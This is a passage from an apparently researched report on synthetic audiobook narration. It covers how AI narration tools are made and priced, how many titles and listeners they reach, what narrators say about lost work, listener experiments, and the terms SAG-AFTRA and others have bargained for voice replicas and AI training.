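The evidence of lasting harm is strongest for people who already worked in an occupation when it declined. Automation pushed some operators out of work, and those who still had jobs ten years later were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Americans in declining occupations worked at least as much as others but earned less over 20 years. Operators over 25 lost the most work. Age probably hurt musicians too, since they had trained for longer than operators and their skills were harder to use elsewhere. Cinema musicians also had to change occupation during the Depression, when even young newcomers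 struggled in the worst-hit cities. A lasting loss well above 5 percent therefore seems likely for cinema musicians, although none of these studies measured it.

Entrants did better because they could choose another occupation before investing years in one. Whether they could still enter the same occupation depended on what the machine replaced. Sound film needed more actors, so newcomers found work even as careers became shorter. Dial telephones left very few jobs for young operators, and the next generation had to work in offices and restaurants instead. Cinema music was closer to the telephone case, since one recorded score served every theater that rented the film.

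Stars gained from television but often lost from sound film. Television stations hired established performers to do much the same acts for a larger audience, which increased the advantage of being a star. In sound film, silent actors had to speak, which some had never needed to do well, and stardom gave them less protection.

The musicians who recorded film scores in Hollywood resemble Koenig's television stars more than they do silent actors. They played the same instruments as before for a much larger audience, and several studios competed for the best players. But filmgoers did not know their names, so a studio could replace a violinist far more easily than a television station could replace a popular comedian.

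## How synthetic narration is made, priced and sold

An author who wants an audiobook of a 93,000-word novel can hire a narrator, use software with a stock synthetic voice, or use software with a replica of a working narrator's voice. At about 9,300 words per finished hour, each version runs roughly ten hours.

### From text file to audiobook

A hired narrator typically spends 50 to 70 hours on this book. Some of that time goes to problems listeners never notice. A narrator can tell from the sentence whether "St." means "saint" or "street", and can ask the author how to pronounce an invented name.

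With a stock synthetic voice, the author has to do some of this work in advance. Amazon's Virtual Voice makes audiobooks for authors who self-publish ebooks through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP). In *Getting started with audiobooks with virtual voice*, Amazon asks them to proofread the manuscript, put all the text inside chapters, replace chapter-title images with text, and format footnotes as superscripts so that the voice skips them.

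Software then normalizes the text by writing out numbers, dates and abbreviations as words. Some of these are ambiguous, such as "1/2", which could be a fraction or a date. According to Rijo, programmers can settle such cases with a markup language that the World Wide Web Consortium standardized in 2004, which also has tags for pronunciation, pitch, speed and pauses. Authors rarely see the tags because the retail tools hide them behind a pronunciation editor.

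The next step is to generate the speech. Older systems either joined fragments of recorded speech or built a voice from a set of adjustable parameters. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind published WaveNet, a neural network that produced the sound wave directly, at tens of thousands of points per second. Listeners rated its speech more natural than that of both older kinds. KDP authors can now choose from 80 voices, according to Amazon's *Learn more about audiobooks with virtual voice*, and can use a different one for each chapter. Amazon advertises that an author can make an audiobook "in minutes", though it may take up to 72 hours to go on sale.

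The author can then correct pronunciation, pauses and speed in an online editor. If the author later revises the ebook, Amazon carries these corrections over to the new audio, whereas a human narrator would have to return to the studio.

Authors largely decide how carefully to check the result. Amazon's instructions treat previewing as optional. Spotify's tools work in much the same way, using voices from the software company ElevenLabs, but Spotify publishes nothing until the author approves it. But this book takes ten hours to hear in full, so an author who finishes in minutes can't have checked it. Albanese (2026), in *Spotify Expands Audiobook Creation Tools for Indie Authors to 21 New Markets*, reports that more than 60 percent of the manuscripts uploaded to Spotify's tools have been published. Some of the other authors may still be editing, and some may not have liked what they heard.

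A voice replica goes through the same steps, but the company first builds the voice from licensed recordings of one person. In the trial version on ACX, the narrator returns as an editor, checking the replica's reading for wrong pronunciations and poor pacing. Outside ACX, the actor Michael Caine agreed to have his voice cloned for a new audio edition of the *Odyssey*, according to the Audio Publishers Association's *June 2026 News Roundup* (2026).

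### What the software still gets wrong

Ama Dadson's company, AkooBooks Audio, is building an audiobook market in Africa largely with ElevenLabs' synthetic voices, in places where hiring many narrators would cost too much. But she told a conference in Madrid in February 2026 that the voices convey emotion poorly and do badly with accents and with languages other than English. The New Publishing Standard, a trade site that covered the conference, adds that synthetic readings in Twi, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba are not yet good enough to sell.

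At the same conference the publishing consultant George Walkley said that synthetic voices are adequate for news, information and reference books, but that their weaknesses are more obvious in immersive fiction. The New Publishing Standard argues that this difference is temporary, because developers have trained their systems mostly on material from news and information publishers, and the voices would read novels better if trade publishers supplied good recordings. That may well be right, but the study it cites in support compared pieces of writing and did not test voices.

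These are the opinions of people in the trade, and the voices may have improved since February. Pronunciation remains a problem, at least for unusual names. In November 2026 Spotify was still asking authors to set the pronunciations themselves before publishing. A fantasy novel with forty invented names would need more of this work than a guide to personal finance.

### What a ten-hour book costs

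At ACX's quoted rates, ten finished hours of audio cost about $4,000, including editing and mastering. The big self-service tools are currently free for authors. The terms below come from ACX, Amazon's *Pricing, royalties, and reports for audiobooks* and Spotify's page for authors, except the terms for replicas, which come from a 2024 Bloomberg report that Siegler quotes in *Amazon Finds a Path for AI to Augment Creatives*.

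| Route | Price of a ten-hour book | Terms for the author |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator, paid a fee | About $4,000 | Keeps both halves of the ACX royalty, 50 percent in total |
| Narrator, royalty share | Nothing up front | Keeps 25 percent and gives the narrator 25 percent for seven years |
| Amazon Virtual Voice | Free "at this time" | 40 percent royalty; list price of $3.99 to $14.99; US only; still a beta test |
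| Spotify's tools | Free for the first five books | May sell the audiobook elsewhere; must have a validated payment profile |
| Voice replica on ACX | No fee reported | Shares the royalty with the narrator |

For an author without $4,000, the realistic alternative to Virtual Voice is a royalty share, which also costs nothing up front. On a $10 sale, the author would receive $4 from Virtual Voice and $2.50 from a royalty share, if both royalties applied to the full price. The narrator's edition would have to bring in 60 percent more revenue for the author to earn as much. The author would also have to find a narrator willing to work 50 hours or more on a book that might not sell.

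For an author who can afford a narrator's $4,000 fee, the case for hiring one depends heavily on whether a better performance sells more copies or justifies a higher price. Suppose the audiobook costs $10 and sells equally well in either version. The author earns $5 a copy from the narrator's edition and $4 from the synthetic one, so hiring the narrator pays better only after 4,000 sales. If listeners would pay $20 for the human reading and the synthetic one stayed at $10, the author would earn $10 a copy from the narrator's edition and come out ahead after 667 sales.

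Royalties can be well below 40 percent of the list price, because Amazon may discount the audiobook and many Audible members pay with credits. For a credit purchase, Amazon multiplies the list price by 40 percent and then by an "allocation factor", which is the revenue from members divided by the total regular price of the titles they chose. If members paid $50 million for titles whose regular prices totaled $100 million, the factor would be 0.5, and a $10 audiobook would earn its author $2.

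Many of these audiobooks are also included in Amazon's *Kindle+*, a subscription for unlimited reading and listening. It pays the author only the first time a customer reads or hears each page, so a subscriber who reads the ebook and then listens to the audiobook brings in nothing extra.

Authors who use the free tools are also limited in where they can sell. Spotify lets them sell their audiobooks through other retailers, but ACX, the usual way for independent authors to reach Audible, still prohibits synthetic narration unless Amazon has authorized it. The New Publishing Standard puts Audible's share of the American market at roughly 63 percent. To reach Audible's listeners with a synthetic voice, an independent author more or less has to use Amazon's own tools.

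Amazon's restrictions are tighter for ebooks in KDP Select, the program that puts books into Kindle+. Every audio edition of such a book must be exclusive to Audible. An author who withdraws the synthetic audiobook is still bound until the current 90-day period ends. Authors outside KDP Select can make one free edition with Amazon and another with Spotify.

Amazon also tells authors in the beta test to keep their experience confidential and not to share screenshots of its help pages. This is probably one reason there are so few independent accounts of how well the tool works.

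### How the products spread

Google began in December 2020 with a trial tool for publishers and 20 free audiobooks of public-domain works. By 2022, publishers in six countries could choose from more than 35 voices, and Google paid them 52 percent of the revenue. According to Rijo, Google presented the tool as a way to test demand for an audiobook before paying a narrator. Used this way, a synthetic edition might create work for narrators, but only on the books that sold.

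Apple followed in January 2023 through two distributors, Draft2Digital and Ingram CoreSource. It started with romance and other fiction, which synthetic voices supposedly read least well. One likely reason is that independent authors publish a lot of romance and often cannot afford narrators.

Amazon opened Virtual Voice to some American authors on Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) in November 2023. At the time, only 4 percent of books published through KDP had an audiobook, an Amazon spokesperson told Publishers Weekly. In 2024 Audible invited a small group of American narrators to make replicas of their own voices. Virtual Voice has since expanded beyond English to Spanish, French and Italian, but Amazon still called it a beta when it updated its *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Audiobooks with Virtual Voice* (2026) in October.

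In May 2025 Audible extended its offer from individual authors to publishers (Audible, 2025). Selected publishers could have Audible handle the whole production or run the software themselves, with more than 100 voices in four languages. Audible also announced two kinds of automatic translation. The first translates the text, which a narrator or a synthetic voice then reads. The second converts an existing recording into another language in the original narrator's voice, so a narrator who speaks only English could appear to read the book in Italian. The announcement gave no prices for any of these services.

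Spotify has moved fastest in 2026. In 2025 it began accepting audiobooks that authors had made with ElevenLabs' paid software. In May 2026 Spotify (2026) announced a closed test of free tools on its website for authors. It later opened them to independent authors throughout the United States. In November it added new Spanish voices and extended the tools to independent authors in 21 more countries, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Spain and Mexico. Author registrations have more than doubled since the American launch.

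The potential audience is growing too. Carrenho (2026) reports in *Spotify's Next Audiobook Market?* that Spotify planned to offer audiobooks in more than 180 countries and territories by the end of the year, up from 22. Spotify has more than 750 million users, though most use it for music.

Audible has also begun to use synthetic speech for things other than books. In November it announced that its software would narrate short introductions to audiobooks, as Albanese reported in *Audible Harnesses AI to Expand Features for Listeners* (2026).

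### Many titles, few listeners

More than 40,000 audiobooks on Audible carried the Virtual Voice label by May 2024, six months after the launch. VoxBooster (2026), a voice-software vendor that compiles statistics from the press, gives a more recent but less reliable figure of 50,000 to 60,000 or more by mid-2025. No comparable count covers Google, Apple and Spotify, so the total across all platforms could be much higher.

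Publishers reported more than 750,000 active audiobook titles in 2025, about 225,000 (43 percent) more than the year before. The Audio Publishers Association, the American trade body that collects these figures, noted that publishers had released more synthetic audiobooks but did not say what share of the increase was synthetic.

Synthetic audiobooks accounted for 0.03 percent of sales revenue in 2025, according to the association's release, which Price (2026) reproduces in *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion*. That comes to about $730,000, which would pay narrators to record some 180 books like the novel above. Only 16 percent of audiobook listeners had ever heard a synthetic one.

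The true figure could be higher. The survey relies on companies to report their own sales, and the previous year's participants, listed in Publishers Weekly (2025), were mainly large publishers, along with Audible. It is unclear whether Audible counts self-published authors' sales. If it doesn't, the survey misses most of Virtual Voice.

Listening figures avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. Audible has announced more than 50 million minutes of listening to AI audio, or about 830,000 hours, according to Friedman (2026). Audible puts all listening on its service in 2025 at nearly 6 billion hours. If the 50 million minutes cover a year, synthetic narration accounted for about 0.014 percent of the total. If they cover only a month, the annual share at that rate would still be under 0.2 percent.

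The same 830,000 hours would be enough for about 83,000 complete listens to a ten-hour book, or roughly two for each of the 40,000 titles. Listening is uneven, though. A few titles have succeeded, while a great many have never been played to the end.

### Which books get a synthetic voice

Most books have no audiobook. In September 2026 Spotify put the number of audiobooks at about one million and the number of ebooks at over 40 million, or about one audiobook for every 40 ebooks. In March Audible had said there were fewer than two million audiobooks and 100 to 150 million print books and ebooks, a share of at most 2 percent. Amazon says 5 percent of the books it sells have an audiobook. The companies count different things, and all of them want to sell more audiobooks, but the gap is very large by any of these figures.

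Narrators could not have closed the gap at current prices. If each of the other 39 million ebooks were as long as this novel, recording them all would cost about $156 billion, more than 60 times what Americans spent on audiobooks in 2025.

The companies aim their synthetic voices at three parts of this gap. The largest is independently published ebooks. Chester Lau, who runs Spotify's work with authors, said the tools were for "books that would never have made it into audio." The second is publishers' backlists, the older titles they still sell. Audible (2025) told publishers at the Frankfurt Book Fair that backlist titles account for nearly 80 percent of listening hours on its service, so an old book can be worth producing if production is cheap enough. The third is books in languages with small audio catalogs. Spanish, for example, has only about 50,000 audiobooks for 486 million native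 speakers, according to Audible (2025).

Virtual Voice has so far made little difference to the first group. In 2024, when more than 40,000 synthetic titles were on sale, 96 percent of books published through KDP had no audiobook, the same proportion as at the launch. This must be partly because Amazon limited the beta test to selected authors. Many authors may also see little point in an audiobook that hardly anyone will buy, even when it costs them nothing to make.

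Amazon does not allow Virtual Voice for an ebook that already has an audiobook on Audible, so an author cannot add a cheap synthetic edition there alongside a narrator's recording. The rule protects narrators' future work much less, because every new book starts without an audiobook, including those for which the author would otherwise have hired a narrator.

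## Narrators' work and pay since synthetic narration arrived

If software is taking books that narrators would otherwise have recorded, narrators' bookings and earnings should show it, but there seems to be no regular public count of either. The evidence is publishers' sales figures, surveys of voice performers, a few narrators' own accounts and experiments on listeners. Most of it does not measure narrators' income.

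### A growing market

American audiobook revenue was $1.8 billion in 2022, according to the Audio Publishers Association's *APA Sales & Consumer Data* (2023). It grew 13 percent in 2024, to $2.22 billion, according to Publishers Weekly's *Audiobook Sales Rose 13% in 2024 to $2.2 Billion* (2025). In 2025 it grew another 9 percent, to Price's figure of $2.43 billion. British sales rose 10 percent to £255 million, according to Self-Publishing Advice. In 2022, 45 percent of American adults had ever listened to an audiobook. By February 2026, 58 percent had, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

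Little of this growth reaches narrators automatically. Narrators paid a flat fee benefit from higher sales only if publishers commission more audiobooks or pay more for each one. Much of the new revenue may come from recordings that publishers paid for years ago, since Audible says backlist titles account for nearly 80 percent of listening hours. Narrators on a royalty share gain only when their own titles sell more.

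The number of titles would probably be a more relevant measure of narrators' work if it excluded synthetic audiobooks, but the 225,000 or so titles that publishers added in 2025, a 43 percent increase, include them. Narrators would have recorded about 112,500 of the added titles if half were synthetic, or about 22,500 if nine in ten were. Even these figures may be too high for one year's work, since a publisher that joined the survey in 2025 would have added its older recordings to the count.

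Revenue also grew much more slowly than the number of titles, so average revenue per title fell from about $4,200 to $3,200. This would hurt narrators who depend on royalties, but most royalty-share work is for independent authors, whose sales the survey may not include.

### Voice performers who say they have lost work

The most direct evidence of lost work comes from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American group that campaigns for laws against cloning voices without consent. For *The State of Voiceover* (2026), NAVA surveyed 1,379 people anonymously between January 22 and February 22, 2026, recruiting them through social media, Facebook groups for voice performers and its own contact list of about 4,000. Twenty-one percent said they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices. In the previous year's survey, which used similar recruitment and had 1,305 responses, the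 share was nearly 15 percent (NAVA, 2025).

Two random samples would be very unlikely to differ this much by chance. But these performers chose whether to answer, and those who had lost work had more reason to. Twenty-one percent of 1,379 is about 290 people. If they were all on NAVA's contact list, and no one else on it had lost work, the share for the whole list would be about 7 percent.

The survey could also understate the problem, because it counts only losses that performers know about. Some of NAVA's respondents heard from a client that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper. Others saw a client's work stop with little or no notice, or came across a synthetic version of their own voice. A client's explanation is fairly good evidence, but a client who stops calling may have run out of money or hired someone else. Clague raised this problem in 1931, when he called workers poor judges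 of why they had lost their jobs. Narrators may often not know they have lost work, because an author who tries Amazon's Virtual Voice instead of holding auditions has no reason to tell the narrators who would have auditioned.

It is also unclear whether losses are speeding up. NAVA's wording seems to cover work lost at any time, while BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026), a news report on the group's lobbying, describes the 21 percent as losses in the past year. If the question covered losses at any time, the share would tend to rise every year, even if fewer people were losing work for the first time. Performers who lost one small job also count the same in this figure as those who lost most of a year's income.

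NAVA's members do many kinds of voice work, and their largest losses may be outside audiobooks. BriefGlance mentions online courses, corporate training and independent video games as areas where clients use synthetic voices for their low price and speed. This could help explain why a fifth of voice actors reported losses even though synthetic narration brought in only 0.03 percent of audiobook revenue.

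The Voiceovers Team's *State of the Industry Report 2025* surveyed subscribers to a British voiceover site. Of the respondents, 58 percent called the industry unhealthy, 30 percent were neutral and 12 percent called it healthy. The results were less gloomy than the year before, though financial pressures remained. People who leave the trade probably cancel their subscriptions, so the results can improve simply because the worst-affected performers have left.

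Employers give a different account. *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026) describes a white paper that the consultancy Dosdoce produced for the Frankfurt Book Fair. Dosdoce surveyed 85 people, half of them from production studios and most of the others from publishers. Eighty-five percent used AI at some stage of audio production, and 15 percent worked only with humans. Because the first figure covers every stage, it is weak evidence of how many had replaced a narrator. Respondents said they used AI alongside people rather than in place of them.

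They also reported cost savings of 20 to 50 percent by the second and third years, well below the 85 to 95 percent that software companies promise. A studio could achieve the reported savings without replacing any narrators. At ACX's quoted rates, editing and mastering make up half the price of an audiobook, so automating both could cut the studio's costs by up to 50 percent and still let it pay the narrator in full. The first people to lose work would then be editors and proofers, along with narrators who charge for doing their own editing.

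Clients' objections also protect some narration work. In Dosdoce's survey, half of the barriers to wider use of synthetic voices were limits that literary agents, publishers and authors had set. Their reasons included the quality of the voices, doubts about listeners' reactions and a wish to protect narrators. Narrators would lose some of that protection if the voices improved or listeners stopped minding them.

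### Low fees, busy stars and income from replicas

Narrators complained about pay before they faced competition from synthetic voices. Julia Whelan, who according to KQED has narrated more than 700 titles, told the Associated Press that for narrators "the financial aspect makes zero sense." She once recorded 70 books in a year because, she said, rates were so low that a beginner needed that many to get by. She also objected that narrators receive no royalties when a book succeeds, which is true of those paid a flat fee. Whelan has since founded a company, Audiobrary, to pay narrators more fairly.

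Recording 700 books at 70 a year would take ten years, so Whelan must have started well before Apple and Amazon began selling synthetic narration. Synthetic narration therefore cannot have caused the low rates she remembers. She doesn't say exactly how low they were. At the rate of $200 per finished hour that Rijo quotes, 70 ten-hour novels would bring in $140,000, so she was presumably earning a far lower rate or reading much shorter books.

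Synthetic narration could make this older problem worse even for narrators who keep their bookings, because an author who can produce an audiobook for free has less reason to pay a narrator's usual fee.

Freelance narrators can earn less per hour even when their rates stay the same, because they do so much unpaid work. Emily Ellet, the narrator whom annehelen interviewed in *How an Audiobook Narrator Organizes*, also produces recordings, runs her social media, does her own administration and manages subcontractors. If bookings became harder to find, a narrator like Ellet would probably spend more time on marketing and auditions, and so earn less per hour.

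Some narrators have more work than ever. Michigan Public's *He's the voice of romantasy audiobooks' biggest heartthrobs. He's never been busier* (2026) profiles Anthony Palmini, who reads popular "romantasy" novels (romances set in fantasy worlds), including *A Court of Thorns and Roses*. His success shows that synthetic narration has not ended demand for well-known readers in a popular genre. It is weak evidence about beginners, because their likely clients are the independent authors Amazon and Spotify built their free tools for.

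A few performers earn good money from synthetic voices. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes one who earns that income from a single day of recording. To earn as much from narration at $200 per finished hour, she would have to record about 25 finished hours a month, or two and a half ten-hour novels. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* reports that a technology company offered voice actors up to $80,000 for 19 hours of work on an AI project, while a national advertising campaign might pay $6,000.

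These cases made the news because they are unusual. Nearly a third of voice actors have been asked to license their voice for AI, often for a one-time fee, according to BriefGlance. In the 2025 survey, 60 percent told NAVA they would be open to having a synthetic version of their voice.

Demand for voices may limit how many performers earn money from synthetic narration more than performers' willingness to provide them does. Even if each of Virtual Voice's 80 voices came from a different performer who was paid for every book, at most 80 people would earn anything from them. A few performers could therefore earn a lot from synthetic narration without that income replacing much of what the others lose.

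### Listening tests

Narrators may lose more work if listeners accept software in their place. *Who cares about artificial intelligence?* (Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues, University of Vienna, 2026) tested this acceptance with literary audiobooks, which rely heavily on a reader's expression.

For *AI Voices and The Audiobook*, Ahrens-Schwabe and Kosch (2025) ran an experiment with 500 German audiobook listeners. They randomly assigned people to hear either professional recordings or AI versions of the same passages, which they had made with ElevenLabs' software. They told some people in each group that the voice was AI, including some who were hearing a human. Each person heard four one-minute excerpts and rated the narrator after each.

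Ahrens-Schwabe and colleagues found that people rated human and synthetic voices almost identically. Telling people that they were hearing AI did not affect the comparison, nor did the presence of dialogue. People who liked technology compared the voices slightly differently from others, which was the strongest of several weak effects. The researchers concluded that synthetic voices are currently a viable substitute for human narration for listeners.

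With about 250 people hearing each kind of voice, an experiment like this would usually detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is fairly small, so the researchers probably didn't miss a strong preference for the human readers. But each person heard only four minutes of audio, and a voice that is pleasant for a minute can become tiresome after six hours. Listeners also can't tell from short excerpts whether a narrator keeps each character's voice consistent, or delivers a line in chapter two in a way that makes sense once they know the ending.

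A commercial test had even better results for software. In May 2026 the survey firm Edison Research played excerpts from a science-fiction thriller to 1,005 American fiction listeners, half of whom heard a single human narrator. The others heard a version from Spoken, an AI audiobook company, with a different synthetic voice for each character. Spoken commissioned the study, as SSRS's *Surprise, Many People Prefer AI Audiobooks, New Study Finds* notes. The main results come from SSRS's *In Largest Study of Its Kind*:

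| Share of listeners who | Synthetic cast | One human narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed it favorably overall | 61% | 53% |
| Rated the narration highly | 66% | 60% |
| Found it engaging | 58% | 49% |
| Thought the narration was human | 61% | 65% |
| Would be likely to buy, after learning how Spoken's version was made | 46% | 49% |

The first three rows are for scenes with several characters, where a cast has an obvious advantage over one reader. In other passages, listeners preferred the human. The study therefore doesn't show that Spoken's voices are better than a person's, but it may still be a realistic comparison for an author who can afford a synthetic cast but not a full human one.

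SSRS also goes too far in treating the buying intentions as evidence that there is "no commercial barrier" to AI audiobooks. With about 500 people in each group, the results are consistent with anything from a nine-point disadvantage for the synthetic version to a three-point advantage. People also tend to say they would spend more than they actually do.

Other experiments have also found that people often can't tell synthetic voices from human ones, but their results differ on whether people like both equally. The Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* (2025) reports that listeners often mistook synthetic voices for human ones but still found them less attractive. The 75 listeners heard only a short utterance in several emotional tones, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to a whole novel.

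Knowing that a voice is synthetic also matters more in some settings than in others. *Study: Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air* (Coats 2026) describes a blind test in which 1,326 weekly radio listeners gave human and synthetic voices nearly identical scores. Their reactions diverged once they learned which was which. The Vienna researchers found no such effect for audiobooks. This may be because people expect a radio presenter to be speaking to them, whereas an audiobook narrator reads someone else's words.

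### What listeners say and what they buy

Audiobook listeners seem to be getting warier of synthetic narration. The share who told the Audio Publishers Association that they were willing to try a synthetic audiobook fell from 70 percent in 2025 to 61 percent in 2026, according to Price. The 2026 survey included 1,020 audiobook listeners, so the drop is probably too large to be chance. Only 16 percent of them had ever heard a synthetic audiobook. PPC Land points out that respondents were not asked why they had changed their minds. They may have disliked what they heard, or objected to AI in general.

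Their answers also depend heavily on the question. Edison carried out both the association's survey and the Spoken test. Before playing the excerpt, it found that only 31 percent were likely to listen to an AI audiobook, half the share who were willing to try one. After hearing Spoken's version, 65 percent said they would likely listen to an audiobook of that kind. Since the answers changed this much after a short sample, they are a poor guide to how people will behave in a few years.

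Synthetic narration brought in almost none of the industry's revenue in 2025, but this doesn't show that listeners reject the voices. Most synthetic audiobooks are of books that were unlikely to sell in any version, and human readings of them might have sold nearly as badly.

The best comparison would be between human and synthetic versions of the same book sold at the same price. Amazon prevents this for most independent authors on Audible by banning them from adding a Virtual Voice edition alongside an existing audiobook. Listeners in the largest American audiobook store therefore rarely choose between a person and software reading the same book, and the author or publisher chooses for them. A narrator can lose the job even if most listeners would have preferred a human, as long as enough of them buy the synthetic version.

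There is some evidence that the narrator affects what people listen to. In *Audio-Based Understanding of Audiobook Narration Appeal* (2026), Elisha, Beguerisse-Díaz and Benetos studied 8,854 recordings from LibriVox, a free library of out-of-copyright books read by volunteers. Some books have been recorded by several people. Page views per day varied almost as much between recordings of the same book as between different books. The researchers took this as a sign that narration matters about as much as content.

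That conclusion is too strong, because recordings of the same book can differ in popularity for many reasons, such as which one a search engine lists first. Measurable features of the sound, including pace, loudness and breathiness, explained only about 9 percent of the variation in views. The researchers got a clearer result from Spotify's private data on how often listeners returned to a recording. When their best model ranked recordings of the same book, its rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with the true order. This is equivalent to picking the more popular of two recordings about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So listeners seem to care who reads to them, but all the readers in this study were human, and a synthetic voice might do better or worse than a typical volunteer.

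### The missing records

The Swedish audiobook service Storytel has something close to the ideal comparison between human and synthetic narration. In February 2024 it introduced the Voice Switcher in Sweden, which lets listeners change between a book's original narrator and several synthetic voices (Storytel 2024). ElevenLabs, which supplied the technology, says nine in ten Storytel customers sometimes give up on a book because they don't connect with the narrator's voice. If so, some listeners may use the synthetic voices to finish books they would otherwise have abandoned, and the narrator would lose nothing. But a publisher that saw many people switching might decide not to hire a narrator for the next book.

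Berglund and Hedman-Dybeck (2025), in *Machines telling stories*, are studying Storytel's listening records and surveying the same listeners about their attitudes. The voices listeners can choose include a replica of a Swedish star narrator and stock synthetic ones, so the records could show whether a familiar voice makes people more willing to listen to synthetic narration. Unlike the Vienna experiment, the records cover whole books and people listening for their own enjoyment.

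To learn what narrators earn, researchers would need the number of finished hours each narrator records in a year and the fees for comparable books, preferably from before 2023. Even perfect listening data would not provide these figures. Researchers would also need to know how many new audiobooks are synthetic and how many of their authors would otherwise have hired a narrator. Estimates of lost work depend heavily on this last number. If 1 percent of the 40,000 Virtual Voice titles on sale in May 2024 had replaced a human recording, narrators would have lost 400 books; at 20 percent, they would have lost 8,000.

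Some of the other figures probably exist already. ACX arranges narrators' contracts, so it would know how many books they record through it each year. SAG-AFTRA's health and retirement funds receive contributions for qualifying audiobook jobs. Records of those contributions could provide a count like the one from the AFM's levy on theater musicians. That count would leave out non-union narrators, but it could show whether union members are recording fewer books or earning less from them.

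## What narrators have bargained for

In early February 2023, a screenshot of one paragraph from an audiobook contract spread through blogs, TikTok and groups for authors and voice artists (Barnum, 2023, *Findaway Voices “Stealing” Rights From Authors and Narrators?*). The contract came from Findaway Voices, which distributes independent authors' audiobooks to retailers. *Findaway Voices authors worry about machine learning at Apple* (Friedman) reports that the paragraph gave Apple a nonexclusive license to use the author's audiobooks for "machine learning training and models." Apple had just begun selling audiobooks with synthetic voices, and some narrators concluded that their own recordings were helping to replace them.

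### The Findaway clause

Authors who had kept old contracts found the clause in versions going back to 2019, according to Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier* (2023). Most people had missed it because it came at the end, under "Program Policies." Apple paid nothing for the license. Authors could opt out by writing to Findaway, which passed their requests on to Apple.

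Narrators could only ask their authors to opt out, because the audiobook's owner granted the license. Findaway's contract with narrators did not mention machine learning, and narrators hired directly by authors had no contract with Findaway.

SAG-AFTRA met Findaway within days. The union argued that narrators who agree to record a book consent only to its distribution, and that no clause about training or imitating voices could take effect until the union had negotiated it. Findaway and Apple immediately agreed to stop using all the files, including older ones, for machine learning. This apparently helped non-union narrators too, since their files were also covered. SAG-AFTRA announced no payment for past use and no deletion of anything Apple had already trained. It also did not rule out future training. According to MusicTech's *Apple and Findaway hit pause on training machines with audiobooks*,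 the union wanted to negotiate safe storage, limits on use and compensation.

Narrators had won a promise from Apple and Findaway, but the clause stayed in the contract and still gave Apple permission to do what it had promised not to do. An author who uploaded a new audiobook in March found the clause there, and Findaway kept it when it updated the contract in May. Findaway told another author that the contract was not negotiable, but that it had opted all Findaway Voices audiobooks out of Apple's program. The author asked why the clause was still there and had received no answer when Writer Beware last reported on the exchange.

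Authors were in a stronger position than narrators because they could withdraw their books. When Findaway later announced new terms of use that would have weakened authors' control of their audiobooks, many took steps to cancel their contracts. Findaway responded publicly the same day and changed the terms, according to Writer Beware's *Outrage Over New Terms of Use at Findaway Voices Forces Change*. A narrator usually can't withdraw a finished recording. Under ACX's (2021) standard terms for live narration, for example, the author owns the copyright in the recording.

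### What SAG-AFTRA's audiobook contracts cover

NAVA's *Replica Studios AMA* (2024) explains that film studios bargain with SAG-AFTRA as a group, while audiobook publishers bargain with it separately. The union has more than 90 audiobook contracts with publishers and producers and thousands of agreements with individual authors, according to VO Atlanta's *Jane Love*, a profile of the union's national director for audiobooks. Terms on AI can therefore differ between publishers.

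Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that as a general rule employers must bargain with the union before they use AI on a union production (*SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, America's Work Force Union Podcast). He added that performers without a union contract lack this protection and should be careful about signing away AI rights.

The number of contracts is a poor measure of how much of the market they cover, because a contract with a large publisher may cover hundreds of books a year and a contract with an author may cover only one. Most of the independent authors who use Amazon's and Spotify's free tools probably never deal with the union.

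### Terms for advertisements and video games

SAG-AFTRA has negotiated detailed terms for voice replicas in other kinds of voice work. In August 2024 it reached an agreement with Narrativ, a company that lets advertisers use replicas of performers' voices. Before using a replica, Narrativ must tell the performer what the ad is for and provide a draft, and the performer can refuse or make a counteroffer, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Narrativ FAQs*. The contract addendum (SAG-AFTRA, 2024) requires Narrativ to delete the replica and the recordings used to make it when a performer ends the license.

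The Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for the advertising industry, has agreed to specific prices. Its *AI Dynamic Audio Waiver* (2026) gives performers who have consented in writing a full session fee for each ad that an advertiser makes with a replica of their voice. The advertiser owes this fee even if the replica came from recordings of non-union work. If the advertiser also uses the replica to customize the ad, the performer gets another half session fee. Unlimited online use then costs $521.92 for four weeks or $1,670.15 for a year.

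Video game performers won similar protection after an 11-month strike that ended in 2025. The new contract requires written consent for any replica, pay for the time a performer spends helping to make it, and detailed reports on how the company uses it. According to Particle News' *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies AI Protections Deal, Concludes 11-Month Video Game Strike*, 95 percent of those voting approved the deal, which immediately raised pay by about 15 percent.

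Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, and the Narrativ agreement likewise halts new uses of replicas during one. Without such a clause, a game company could keep producing new dialogue in the strikers' voices. But the clause only covers replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025) reproduces a May 2025 proposal in which the union defined one kind of replica as software that could generate new performances by "a specific Principal Performer." A stock synthetic voice falls outside that definition, so a company could presumably keep using one during a strike.

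### How the ACX replica program works

ACX began testing voice replicas in September 2024, as Publishers Weekly's *ACX Testing AI Program to Replicate Narrators' Voices* (2024) reported. Only narrators in the United States whom ACX has invited can take part, but others can write to express interest. The steps below come from ACX's *Voice Replica Beta Help for Producers* and *Voice Replica Production FAQ for rights holders*.

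1. The narrator spends about two and a half hours recording scripts. ACX builds the replica from them, which may take several weeks, and the narrator reviews and approves it.
2. An author with a suitable book chooses whether to hear auditions from live narrators, replicas or both. The author can also make an offer directly to a narrator who has a replica.
3. The narrator decides whether to enter the replica for that book. Software generates the audition in about 30 seconds, and the narrator can't edit it.
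4. If the author makes an offer and the narrator accepts, the replica reads the book. The narrator then corrects its pronunciation, pacing and pauses.
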